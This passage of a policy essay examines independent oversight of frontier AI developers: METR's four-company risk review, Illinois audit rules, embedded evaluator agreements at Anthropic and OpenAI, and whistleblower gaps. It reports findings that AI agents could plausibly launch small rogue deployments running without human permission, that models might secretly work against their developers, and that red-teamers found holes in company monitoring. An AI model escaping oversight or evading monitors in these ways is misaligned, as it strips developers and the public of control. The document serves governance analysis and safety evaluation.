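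METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the agents' means (what harm they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

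The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some evaluation reports for approval. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company controlled which of its non-public facts METR could use, and could have them redacted or anonymised. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

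Companies could also leave silently at any time before approving the release of their information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another joined and then left. The possibility of losing a participant gave METR a reason to be gentle. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the design and some of its judgements. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

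The public can therefore learn about the industry's general condition from METR's findings, but not which company has the weakest controls. Customers and regulators need that comparison to put pressure on a particular developer. A legal duty to take part would stop companies from withdrawing quietly and make it easier for METR to name the weakest one. METR planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

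### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits that cover whether a large developer substantially complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to hire an auditor. Auditors must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because few people have this expertise and many of them have worked with the companies they would audit. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, a financial tie that the ban on conflicts does not remove.

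An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories had chosen and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, who published the results in 2013, worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

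Illinois will charge large developers fees from January 2027, so it could pay auditors from a shared fund and assign them itself. Rechecking audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second auditor could measure smoke from the same chimney, because two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a safety argument is sound. The state would also have only three or four qualified organisations to assign at random. Paying auditors centrally would still help, because they would no longer lose income by upsetting a client.

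AB 1405, a 2025 California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct. A register would help officials spot an auditor with a record of bad work, but it wouldn't change who hires the auditor. SB 813, a bill from the same year by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. If developers could choose between certifiers, the most lenient one would attract the most business. The lawsuit defence would make that leniency more harmful, because people injured by a wrongly certified model could lose their claims.

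A strictly independent auditor still needs a standard to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a response to an OpenAI policy blueprint, argues that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods and a pool of certified assessors that don't yet exist. Illinois's start date leaves some time to build them. An audit can't make a weak framework safe, but even before those methods and assessors exist, it can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately, which people outside the companies usually can't do.

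Audits may also help before they begin. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

### What became of the embedded evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and would be able to observe training and talk to staff. Amodei also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

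Within weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

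Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture was a poor first choice, whatever the quality of its staff.

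By mid-October Anthropic had also given METR employee-level access. METR is more independent financially. METR's *Featured Research* says the organization accepts no payment for its evaluation work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. METR's main limitation is its size. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while METR has six people. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

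OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms come from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
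| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | A model's internal workings during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. The agreement contains some good rules. OpenAI can't demand that a finding be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee and can't establish independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal, so the company can't secretly suppress the question.

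thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. They are short, they exclude the company's internal Slack messages, and they restrict whom evaluators may talk to. None of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so none would settle the Midas Project's complaint.

Evaluators have published more work since the pledges. On 20 October METR released a review of a section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Two days later it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. These checks are useful, but they resemble the document review and the attack on Anthropic's monitoring that METR completed before September. Apollo's four months should run into 2027, so it is too early to judge whether OpenAI's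 new arrangements reveal more.

### When employees speak to outsiders

An evaluator can only ask about problems it suspects, but an employee may know that a colleague deleted a bad result or that a manager cancelled a test, and can point an investigator to the right file. Illinois protects covered employees who report violations of its law or a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Large developers there must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell staff about their rights.

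California's SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list third-party evaluators. An employee who tells an evaluator about a hidden failure may therefore have less protection than one who tells the state, even if the company invited the evaluator in.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why this gap matters. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and a company does need to stop employees from giving away trade secrets. But Balesni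 said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties, and embedded evaluators will be less useful if staff are afraid to talk to them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, as long as the evaluators have a duty of confidence. This would let employees speak freely without exposing trade secrets to the public. An employee's account can be mistaken or incomplete, so an evaluator should check it against records.

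### Whether invited reviewers lend unearned credibility

Critics argue that a review can make a company look safer than the evidence warrants. The company picks the reviewer, the question and the documents, then tells customers that independent experts have examined its model. Few people will read far enough to learn that the experts saw one section of one report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust among the company's reasons for inviting outside tests. If a narrow review raises trust in all of a company's safety work, the public may be worse informed than with no review at all.

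Evaluators can reply that invited reviews have produced findings the companies wouldn't have chosen. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start rogue deployments, and it found holes in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Had evaluators refused all invitations, those problems would have gone undiscovered for longer, since no law yet in force gives outsiders a right of access. This is a convincing argument for accepting such work, but a less convincing one about how companies may advertise it, because a reviewer can find real flaws and still give false comfort about everything it didn't examine.

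A common scale for levels of assurance would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a deep audit. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to promote AI auditing, has proposed one with four levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Each report should also open by stating who chose and paid the reviewer, what access the reviewer requested but didn't get, who could redact the text, and whether the company could have stopped publication. METR supplied most of this information for its four-company review, but put much of the detail in a footnote. A law could require companies to repeat this information wherever they cite a review as evidence of safety.
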